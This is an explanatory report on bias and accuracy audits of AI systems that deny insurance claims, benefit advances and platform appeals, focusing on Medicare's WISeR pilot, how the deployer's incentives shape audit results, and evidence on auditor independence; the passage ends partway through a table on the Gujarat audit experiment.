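# Bias audits of AI systems whose errors profit the auditor or its client

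## False denials and the kinds of audit that look for them

Health insurers, benefits agencies and online platforms use AI to help decide which treatments to pay for, which claims look fraudulent and which posts to take down. These systems sometimes allow things that the rules exclude and sometimes refuse things that the rules allow. A false denial is a refusal, fraud finding, removal or rejected appeal that was wrong under the rules that applied. A bias audit checks whether a system's decisions or errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as older claimants or foreign nationals, than on others.

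A false denial often saves money for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions or to advise the people who make them. The deployer also usually runs the audit, hires the auditor or supplies the data. This conflict of interest is mostly absent from audits of, say, speech recognisers.

### Where AI enters the decision

American health insurers decide on coverage at two main points. In prior authorization, they decide before a treatment whether the plan covers it; in claims review, they decide afterwards whether to pay, and how much. Insurers have long used fixed decision trees to generate approvals. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes newer systems that learn from an insurer's past claims to predict the decision on the next one. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible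 AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports, from a survey of large insurers by the association of US state insurance regulators, that 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. Most of this use concerns approvals. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, counted 52 companies that were using or considering AI to approve prior authorization requests under individual plans, and only 9 to deny them. But even a tool that only approves requests affects refusals, because every request it does not approve goes to a reviewer who can refuse it.

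A benefits agency can use AI to choose whom to check. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud with a model that it assessed in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). According to a later DWP transparency record with the same title, the model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests and gives each new one a probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent them. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reported that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less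 than £5 million.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (age, race, disability and the other grounds in British equality law). The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it used no AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures. That denial does not obviously cover a model that picks requests for an official to check.

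On a platform, the "claim" is a user's claim to keep a post, video or account online. Classifiers estimate how likely each item is to break a rule. Software typically removes the clearest cases at once and queues the doubtful ones for human moderators. Users can appeal, and the platform may pass the case to another moderator or run it through software again, so the same system can both remove an item and reject the appeal. It can be hard to settle whether a removal was wrong, because the platform writes the rules and people read them differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that institutions often understand hate speech quite differently from the people who experience it, and that some moderation tools have ended up censoring the users they should protect.

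### Counting the errors

In all three settings a decision has four possible outcomes. The claim is valid or invalid under the rules, and the deployer approves or denies it. Here are 1,000 invented claims to one insurer:

| | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid claim** | 855 | 45 (false denials) | 900 |
| **Invalid claim** | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

This insurer denies 12% of claims, which is unremarkable. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reported that denial rates across American insurers ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025.

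Forty-five people with valid claims received a refusal. An auditor can express that as a share of the denials or as a share of the valid claims:

- Error share of denials = wrong denials ÷ all denials = 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5%
- False denial rate = wrong denials ÷ all valid claims = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%

Both figures are correct, but the insurer would probably rather publish the lower one. A person holding a refusal letter can use the error share to judge how likely the letter is to be wrong. The false denial rate is the chance that a valid claim will be refused, which is more useful to someone who has yet to file one.

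The two can also change independently. Suppose the insurer keeps the same system, which denies 5% of valid claims and 75% of invalid ones, but only 20 of the next 1,000 claims are invalid. It denies 49 valid claims and 15 invalid ones. The false denial rate is still 5%, but the error share has roughly doubled, to 77%. An auditor who compares error shares between two insurers, or between two groups of claimants, may therefore be measuring little more than how common invalid claims are in each.

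The deployer's ordinary records contain only the bottom row of the table, the total numbers of approvals and denials. To fill in the rest, someone has to establish which decisions were right. The most direct way is a re-review, in which qualified people with no stake in the outcome decide a sample of past cases again. The overturn rate (appeals won divided by appeals decided) is cheaper to obtain but a poor substitute. If 10 of the 120 refused claimants appeal and 8 win, the overturn rate is 80%, but it gives no direct evidence about the other 110.

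Some published measures look like one of these but measure something else. DWP reports a "true discovery rate", the share of model-flagged requests that staff then refused. Subtracting that from one gives an error share of flags, the proportion of flagged requests that staff went on to approve. This doesn't show the error share of denials, because the department counts every staff refusal as a correct referral, so wrongly refusing a genuine claimant raises the model's measured performance.

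### What a bias audit adds to an accuracy check

An accuracy check measures how often the system is right overall, which for the invented insurer is 930 times in 1,000. Suppose that 600 of the 900 valid claims come from people under 60 and 300 from people of 60 or more, and that 15 of the false denials fall on the younger group and 30 on the older. The false denial rate is then 2.5% for the younger claimants and 10% for the older ones. This split changes neither the numbers in the table nor the 93% accuracy, so only a comparison between groups shows that an older person with a valid claim is four times as likely to be refused.

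The British model for advances is a real case, though it involves flags rather than final denials. DWP found that staff confirmed fraud among flagged requests 2.9 times as often as in a random comparison sample, which it took as evidence that the model works. But the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused. So the model sent older people to the extra check more often and with less reason. For those whom staff then approved, the harm was usually small, with a median delay of one day. The department conceded that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

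However, a bias audit cannot replace the accuracy check, because a system that wrongly refused 30% of valid claims in every group would show no disparity. Many deployers lack both, though they need them. Humphreys reported that of the 84 insurers that answered the testing questions in the American regulators' survey, 15 did not document the accuracy of their models' results, 21 did not test those results for bias, and 25 did not audit their models.

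### Who carries out the audit

DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by a forum of four British regulators, uses "audit" to mean reading an organisation's governance documents, testing a system's outputs or inspecting its inner workings. Where the deployer may profit from the errors, it is more useful to sort audits by who chooses the auditor and who pays than by what they examine.

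In a self-audit, such as the DWP assessment, the deployer's own staff do the work. They have the best access to the system and are well placed to get a fault repaired, but *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, observes that organisations do not typically publish the results. An earlier fairness analysis by DWP became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the department had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and concluded there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

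In a commissioned audit, the deployer chooses and pays an outside firm to do the work. The best-known examples come from recruitment software, where the client is often the vendor. HireVue, which sells tools for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Both accusations concerned the client's conduct after the auditor had finished.

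In an appointed audit, someone other than the deployer chooses and pays the auditor. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending on Parliament's behalf, is one such auditor. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported the NAO's warning that such models carry an inherent risk of disproportionately selecting claims from people with protected characteristics.

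In an adversarial audit, litigants, journalists, researchers or campaigners examine a system without the deployer's consent, using whatever evidence they can collect or force others to disclose. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. For Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, campaigners obtained DWP's internal documents on the advances model and described the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The department looked at its own statistics for the same model and saw "minimal concerns". Much of the difference between those verdicts comes from how each party interprets a disparity, which is one reason to ask who wrote an audit's conclusion as well as who did the calculations.

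Writers more often classify audits as first-, second- or third-party, but these labels can mislead. Writers broadly agree that a self-audit is first-party, but they disagree about commissioned audits. Raji and colleagues define a second party as a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying, or a firm that the counterparty hires. They count an ostensibly independent firm engaged specifically for the audit as a third party. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls any contractor's audit second-party and keeps "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the target. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) does the same and puts the big accountancy firms among the second parties. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second party can be another team inside the same organisation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is the strictest,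 and classes work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

An appointed audit is third-party on most of these definitions. Some writers also call an adversarial audit third-party, while Raji and colleagues say it isn't what people conventionally mean by an audit. The confusion has practical effects. The recruitment software company pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and that several of its employees had co-written, and many researchers objected in an open letter. The phrase deserves no weight in a deployer's publicity until the reader knows who picked the auditor and who paid.

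### The central problem

The party that holds the data often picks the auditor, and may gain from the errors the audit is meant to find. The DRCF paper points out that this party knows more about the system than the regulator or the claimants do. An audit is supposed to narrow that gap, but the auditor commonly has to rely on material that the deployer selects.

An independently appointed auditor can still depend on information from the body it audits. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into the advances model. IMA (2026) reported that information from DWP, some of it shared during a visit, had assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Yet the department's published statistics show that the model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and that staff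 were no more likely to refuse them once flagged. Both statements can be true because other features of a claim may correlate with nationality, so an assurance about the model's inputs does not settle whether its outcomes are biased.

Profiting from errors is a reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't prove intent. A system can refuse valid claims because a medical record lacks a page or because its designers chose a poor proxy. KFF cites research on algorithms that used past health spending to measure medical need and so greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were lower because they had less access to care. But profit weakens the usual incentive to find such faults. The deployer has a financial reason to look for wrongly approved claims but not for false denials that nobody appeals, which cost it nothing.

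## Working out what the deployer gains from each error

The first step of an audit is to list who gains and who loses from a false denial and from a false approval, which lets through a claim that the rules exclude. An auditor can usually do this from contracts and payment rules, before seeing any decisions. The list shows which errors the deployer has least reason to look for, and whose account of the system needs checking against someone else's.

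A pilot in Medicare, the American federal health insurance for people of 65 and over and some younger disabled people, is a useful case because the government has published the pilot's payment rules. In traditional Medicare, doctors rarely needed approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which requires a review of more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for approval with the help of AI. A doctor or hospital can treat the patient without a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The company, or vendor, is the deployer and CMS is its client.

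| | False denial | False approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Earns a share of the money Medicare did not spend | Earns nothing, and bears the cost of the review |
| **Medicare** | Saves the price of the treatment, less the vendor's share | Pays for a treatment its rules exclude |
| **Patient** | Waits, pays or goes without | May undergo a useless or harmful treatment |
| **Doctor or hospital** | Loses the fee or spends time contesting the refusal | Earns the fee |

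The vendor and its client both gain from a false denial, while the doctor or hospital gains from a false approval. Each side therefore has a stake in the evidence it provides.

### The expected gain from a false denial

Let *g* be what the deployer earns from a false denial that stands, and *p* the probability that someone gets it overturned. If that happens the deployer loses *g* and is back where an approval would have left it. On average, then, a false denial is worth:

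Expected gain = (1 − p) × g + p × 0 = g(1 − p)

This is above zero unless every false denial is overturned. Taking back the deployer's earnings after a successful appeal therefore reduces the incentive but can't remove it. For that, the deployer must also pay a penalty, *F*, each time, large enough to cover the denials that nobody overturned:

g(1 − p) − pF = 0, so F = g(1 − p) ÷ p

For example, if a service costs $2,000 and the deployer keeps 15% of the saving from denying it, *g* is $300. If patients or their doctors appeal 12% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, *p* is 0.12 × 0.80, or 9.6%. The expected gain per denial is then $300 × 0.904, or about $271. Cancelling that gain would take a penalty of $271 ÷ 0.096, or about $2,825, per overturned denial, which is more than nine times the $300 the deployer earns from a denial that stands.

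The illustration uses appeal figures for all denials, but *p* in the formula is the chance that a *false* denial is overturned. That chance is probably higher, since people with valid claims have more reason to appeal and are more likely to win, and a higher *p* means a smaller penalty. An auditor can't measure *p* until a re-review has shown which denials were wrong, so at this first step it is better to try several values.

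Under the formula, a deployer gains more from false denials in groups that appeal less often, which can lead to bias. Suppose one group of claimants appeals 12% of denials and another appeals 4%, with the same success rate. The expected gain from a false denial is $271 in the first group and $290 in the second, and the penalty needed to cancel that gain rises from $2,825 to $9,075. The deployer can exploit this difference without intending to. If it trains a model on past decisions and treats every unreversed denial as correct, the group that appeals less will seem to have submitted more invalid claims.

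### How WISeR pays its vendors

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each refused request:

Payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The amounts in the last column below are invented, as is the 10% discount. The rest comes from the guide.

| Term | How CMS sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | Average Medicare spending on claims that include the service, over the previous 12 months in that state | $2,000 |
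| **Discount** | Share of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary | 10%, leaving $1,800 |
| **Payment rate** | 25% for every service and place | $450 |
| **Quality multiplier** | 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score for the quarter | $450, $427.50 or $405 |

The benchmark leaves out the patient's own share of the bill, and CMS adjusts the benchmark to current local prices. It generally includes other items billed on the same claim for the same day, so it can exceed the price of the service itself. The formula doesn't account for any treatment the patient receives instead, so the vendor's payment does not fall if a patient who is refused an injection has surgery. Because the payment is a percentage, the vendor also earns most from refusing the most expensive services.

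The discount excludes savings that Medicare was already making. Before the pilot, regional contractors reviewed some claims and refused some of those, and CMS does not want to pay a vendor for refusals that would have happened anyway.

The 25% rate is higher than the figures in some published accounts. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, put the vendors' share at up to 20%. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference. The guide, last revised in May 2026, is the better source.

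If the doctor skipped the request and the vendor later refuses the claim, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim. The other terms stay the same.

A vendor can lose its payment in two main ways. The doctor may resubmit the request within 120 days of the first decision and get it approved, or someone may win an appeal after Medicare has refused the claim. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling its account with the vendor. If an appeal succeeds after the account is settled, CMS takes the payment back. The guide lists no fine on top of this for the overturned denial.

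Both routes have gaps. If the doctor tries again after 120 days, CMS treats the request as a new one, so an approval then doesn't cancel the payment for the first refusal. An appeal is harder, because the formal right to appeal begins only when Medicare denies a claim. The doctor must therefore first provide the treatment, knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay for it. A patient who gives up after the first letter never gets the right to appeal.

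With *g* at $450 and the earlier appeal figures, the expected gain from a false denial is about $407 and the cancelling penalty about $4,240. But those figures ignore resubmissions, which may be far more common than appeals. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the Texas vendor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. If every one of those later approvals reversed a refusal, *p* was 22 ÷ 38, or 58%, which lowers the expected gain to $189 and the penalty to about $326. The vendor may have approved some of those requests without ever formally refusing them, so *p* for Texas could be lower. An auditor would want the number and results of resubmissions from every vendor, because no other missing figure changes the answer as much.

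### The safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the agency's reasons for expecting the payment method to discourage wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS audits the vendors' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and scores them for accuracy and speed. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician. The vendor receives at most one payment per patient for a given service and pays for every extra review, so CMS argues that the vendor has a reason to decide correctly the first time. If a vendor performs poorly, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the vendor from the pilot.

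The clinician's review stops software from refusing treatment by itself. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a statement by the Washington vendor Virtix Health, says the company's AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one. However, CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* confirms that the vendors employ these clinicians, so the person who checks a refusal works for the company that earns money from it. That person may also have seen the software's recommendation.

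Under unlimited resubmission, a false denial costs the vendor money only if the doctor persists. If each false denial leads to one further review, that review would have to cost the vendor $189, by the Texas figure, to cancel the expected gain. A routine check of a few missing pages probably costs less, though a long discussion between two specialists might cost more.

The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. A vendor scoring anywhere from 85 to 100 receives full payment, and the lowest possible score costs it 10%. If a vendor with 10,000 payable refusals in a quarter refuses more requests and its score falls from the top band to the bottom, it can make up the loss with about 1,100 extra refusals, provided they are not overturned. With more than that, it earns more than it would have with the original 10,000 and a perfect score. The threat of removal matters more, since a removed vendor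 loses all future payments, but how well it deters errors depends on whether CMS would find them and act on them.

CMS is independent of the vendors and doesn't distribute profits, but the money saved by a false denial stays in Medicare. In the example, Medicare keeps $1,550 of the $2,000 after paying the vendor. Because the pilot is supposed to reduce CMS's spending, an outside re-review would be stronger evidence than CMS's own audit.

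As another safeguard, the guide provides for exemptions from review, starting in July 2026, for doctors and suppliers who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. Vendors can lower this threshold but not raise it, and they earn nothing from requests by exempt doctors. But the vendor decides which requests to approve, so a vendor that wrongly refuses requests also keeps more doctors under review.

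### What the records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced the first thousand or so pages. EFF reports that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients in pain who waited weeks for a decision.

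A second release in October included CMS's letters to four of the six vendors. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no letters had gone out. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start and replied that they had since fixed most of the problems.

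These records show that the vendors were often late and disorganised and that CMS noticed within weeks, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong. A vendor that refuses more than half of its requests could be rejecting valid ones or receiving many with incomplete files. Virtix attributes most of its refusals to missing documents. That complicates the audit, because the guide allows a vendor to refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient evidence. Such a refusal can be correct under the rules even when the patient needs the treatment, and the vendor can earn money from it unless the doctor corrects the file in time.

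CMS's most visible enforcement has concerned speed. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline. Virtix says that its average response time fell from nearly nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week, although many individual decisions could still have been late. A client can check deadlines from timestamps, but checking accuracy means rereading the medical files. EFF's list of the released records includes a guide to the audit process, but no accuracy audit results or bias test. CMS was still producing documents, so their absence from the list doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests.

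The vendors have not always acted in their financial interest. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until it was ready. Automatic approval earns a vendor nothing. It prevents false denials but lets through every invalid request.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a rule before starting it. One reason was that the pilot transfers decisions from Medicare's regional contractors to the vendors. CMS pays the contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide, whereas the vendors' pay depends on refusals. GAO found that this change, together with the new technology,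 "could potentially affect" which claims succeed. It called the effect unclear and did not re-examine any refusals, so its decision is evidence about the vendors' incentive but doesn't show how often they wrongly refuse claims.

GAO also noted that Medicare already pays some contractors by results. Medicare's Recovery Auditors earn a share of the overpayments they recover. Because they work after Medicare has paid, their mistakes usually leave a hospital arguing over money for treatment the patient has already had, whereas a mistake in WISeR can prevent the treatment.

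Evidence from hospitals mostly concerns delay. Hanson reports a survey in which 16 Washington hospitals described procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete and now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. The state hospital association ran the survey, and a senator who opposes the pilot published it. The survey can show that delays occurred, but it can't give a reliable rate for all patients because it covers only 16 hospitals, which have an interest in the outcome.

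The best evidence on how much care patients received comes from comparing health records in the pilot states with those elsewhere. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received epidural steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected in the first six months. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from requests that doctors decided not to make. Medicare saves the full price of those treatments and the vendor earns nothing from them, but an audit of denials will miss them because nobody issued a denial.

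The low approval rate in Texas is similarly ambiguous. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but they cover a different mix of services and their doctors are used to the paperwork. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, expects some difference from those plans, especially at first. If unfamiliar paperwork explains the low rate, approvals should rise as doctors learn the requirements. A re-review could test this by separating requests denied because the file was incomplete from those denied because the rules exclude the treatment.

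### The pilot in Congress

Opponents have tried to repeal the pilot and to cut off its funding. After GAO's decision, Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal the pilot under a law that lets Congress overturn recent rules. In July 2026, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up the resolution, which Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, described as a party-line vote.

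Opposition also came from the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee, which in June approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026. Opponents can try again in the next spending bill, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Without a change, the pilot is due to continue until the end of 2031, and CMS has said that it may add services and regions. A planning document that EFF obtained mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. Several of these cost far more than an injection, so adding them would raise *g*.

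### Insurers that receive a fixed sum per member

Private insurers often have more money at stake in each decision than a WISeR vendor does. An insurer that receives a fixed premium for each member keeps what it doesn't spend on care and running costs, within legal limits. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government similarly pays the plan a set amount per member. If such an insurer wrongly refuses a $2,000 service, *g* is the full $2,000. At the 9.6% reversal rate from the illustration, the expected gain is $1,808 and the cancelling penalty is about $18,800.

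However, the auditor has to check who bears the cost. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. A false denial then saves the employer money, and the insurer gains only if its contract rewards lower spending.

A refusal can also cost the insurer money later. Someone who doesn't get an early treatment may need a more expensive one. If *L* is the expected extra cost to the same insurer, the gain from refusing falls to g(1 − p) − L. For a cheap drug that prevents hospital admissions, the gain may well be negative, in which case the insurer does better by approving the drug. The effect is weaker when the benefit is years away, because the member may have moved to a competitor by then.

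American law also requires most insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on care and quality improvement, generally 80% in plans for individuals and small employers and 85% in plans for large employers and in Medicare Advantage. Insurers that spend less must return the difference. An insurer might have $100 million in premiums and an 85% minimum. If it spends $88 million on care, wrongly refusing a $2,000 claim adds $2,000 to what it keeps. If it spends $84 million, it already owes a $1 million refund, and the same refusal only adds to the refund. So the rule can remove the gain for an insurer below the minimum while leaving it intact for one above. Over several years the rule can even favour higher spending on care, because 15% of a larger premium is more money.

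Reputation also discourages refusals, because an insurer known for refusing treatment can lose members and employers' contracts. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that nearly 70% of Americans consider prior authorization a burden, and that insurers such as UnitedHealthcare have reduced their use of it. But this pressure depends on people noticing the errors, and a patient who accepts a false denial as correct won't complain about it. Patients in WISeR also can't choose another vendor, so a vendor's reputation matters mainly to CMS, which decides whether to keep the vendor.

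### Errors that profit someone else

Doctors and hospitals that charge for each treatment have the opposite incentive, to provide and bill for too much. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) presents this argument for the pilot, though it criticises the pilot. CMS has cited an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. Even if the true share is much lower, an auditor who counted only false denials would give a perfect mark to a system that approved everything. An audit should therefore count both false denials and false approvals, and record the harm to patients alongside the money, because the vendor loses no money when a patient spends a month in avoidable pain.

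The gains differ outside health insurance. A benefits agency saves the payment it refuses and can sometimes charge a penalty as well, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when its software wrongly accused people of fraud. A platform that wrongly rejects an appeal often saves only the cost of a human review. In each case the auditor should calculate *g* separately for the deployer, its client and any contractor paid by results, because a rule that removes one party's gain may not affect another's.

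## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

A deployer that profits from false denials has little reason to rehire an auditor who finds many of them. If the deployer also chooses and pays the auditor, it can get a lenient report without asking for one, because the auditor knows that the client prefers such a report and decides whether to renew the contract.

Audited companies often choose and pay their own auditors. New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's rules for large platforms both require an outside auditor but allow this arrangement. UnitedHealth commissioned the outside reviews of its own practices. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not identify the auditor. However, about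 two-thirds of the audits were only proposals, so these figures reflect what researchers plan more than what companies do.

### How payment can change a report

Suppose an audit firm makes $50,000 profit on each annual audit and expects a satisfied client to stay for four more years. A critical report that ends the contract would cost the firm $200,000. No penalty for false reports can outweigh that loss unless someone rechecks the audits. If an outside body rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false report, the firm would have to lose more than $200,000 ÷ 0.2, or $1 million, each time it was caught for honest reporting to be more profitable.

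Few auditors would do this calculation. But clients keep the firms whose reports they like, so over time a market can fill with lenient auditors even if none changes a finding to please a client.

Credit ratings offer a natural test of whether it matters who pays, because one agency changed its payer. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the safety of companies' bonds until July 1974, when it began charging the companies instead. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once companies did, by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had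 more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating may still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors still paid. Bonsall attributes this to companies sharing more private information with the agencies they hire. Both findings can be true, since an agency can become better informed and more generous at the same time.

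The evidence against letting auditors sell other services to their clients is stronger. Indian rating agencies have to disclose what companies pay them for consulting, and Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Agencies that also sold the company consulting rated it 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher on average. Their consulting clients also defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, which suggests that the higher ratings did not come from knowing the clients better. Both effects grew with the amount paid. The agencies ran their consulting through separate subsidiaries, which evidently did not solve the problem. A firm that audits an insurer's claims model and hopes to help build the next one has much the same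 conflict of interest.

Changing who pays for an audit can replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which investor-paid ratings leaned towards the position those investors held. Hospitals that fund an audit of refused claims have a similar stake in its findings.

Confidentiality clauses add to the client's control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models. It reports that outside assessors now usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the assessor was. An assessor who needs the company's permission to test its next model may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

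A client that can keep audits secret can profit even from honest ones. Suppose 20% of an insurer's denials are wrong and three honest auditors each check a random sample of 200. Chance alone will make their estimates differ, and the lowest of the three will average about 17.6%. Differences in how strictly the auditors read the rules would widen the gap. If the insurer publishes only the lowest figure, it has understated its error rate even though every auditor did the work properly. A public register that lists each audit before it starts would at least show that two reports are missing.

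### Bias the auditor doesn't notice

An auditor of denials must decide many unclear cases, such as whether a doctor's brief note proves that a patient has already tried physiotherapy. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls it "moral seduction" when professionals drift towards a client's interests without realising it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favour the party they work for, using 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accountancy firms. Each auditor read five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others (p =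 0.037). They also valued the company's position more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but the pressure was also modest because nobody's fee or next contract depended on the answer. The consent form had also warned participants that the study was about auditor bias.

The second experiment involved 112 people who were not professional auditors. In groups of four, they played the buyer and the seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers valued the company publicly and then privately, and the researchers paid them a bonus for private valuations close to those of impartial experts. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the advisers believed their public valuations.

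Forensic experts who score offenders' files for risk do work closer to rereading a refused claim. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same files, leading some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researcher Daniel Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the team was surprised by how easily it found this "allegiance effect".

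Telling auditors to be objective is a weak safeguard, because biased auditors may believe they have followed the instruction. A more useful safeguard is to keep the people who reread the files from learning who is paying them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The factory chose and paid the firm. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing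 readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a new system, which the researchers began with the regulator in 2009. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities to the new rules.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
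| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| **Fee** | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| **Rechecks** | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings, unannounced |
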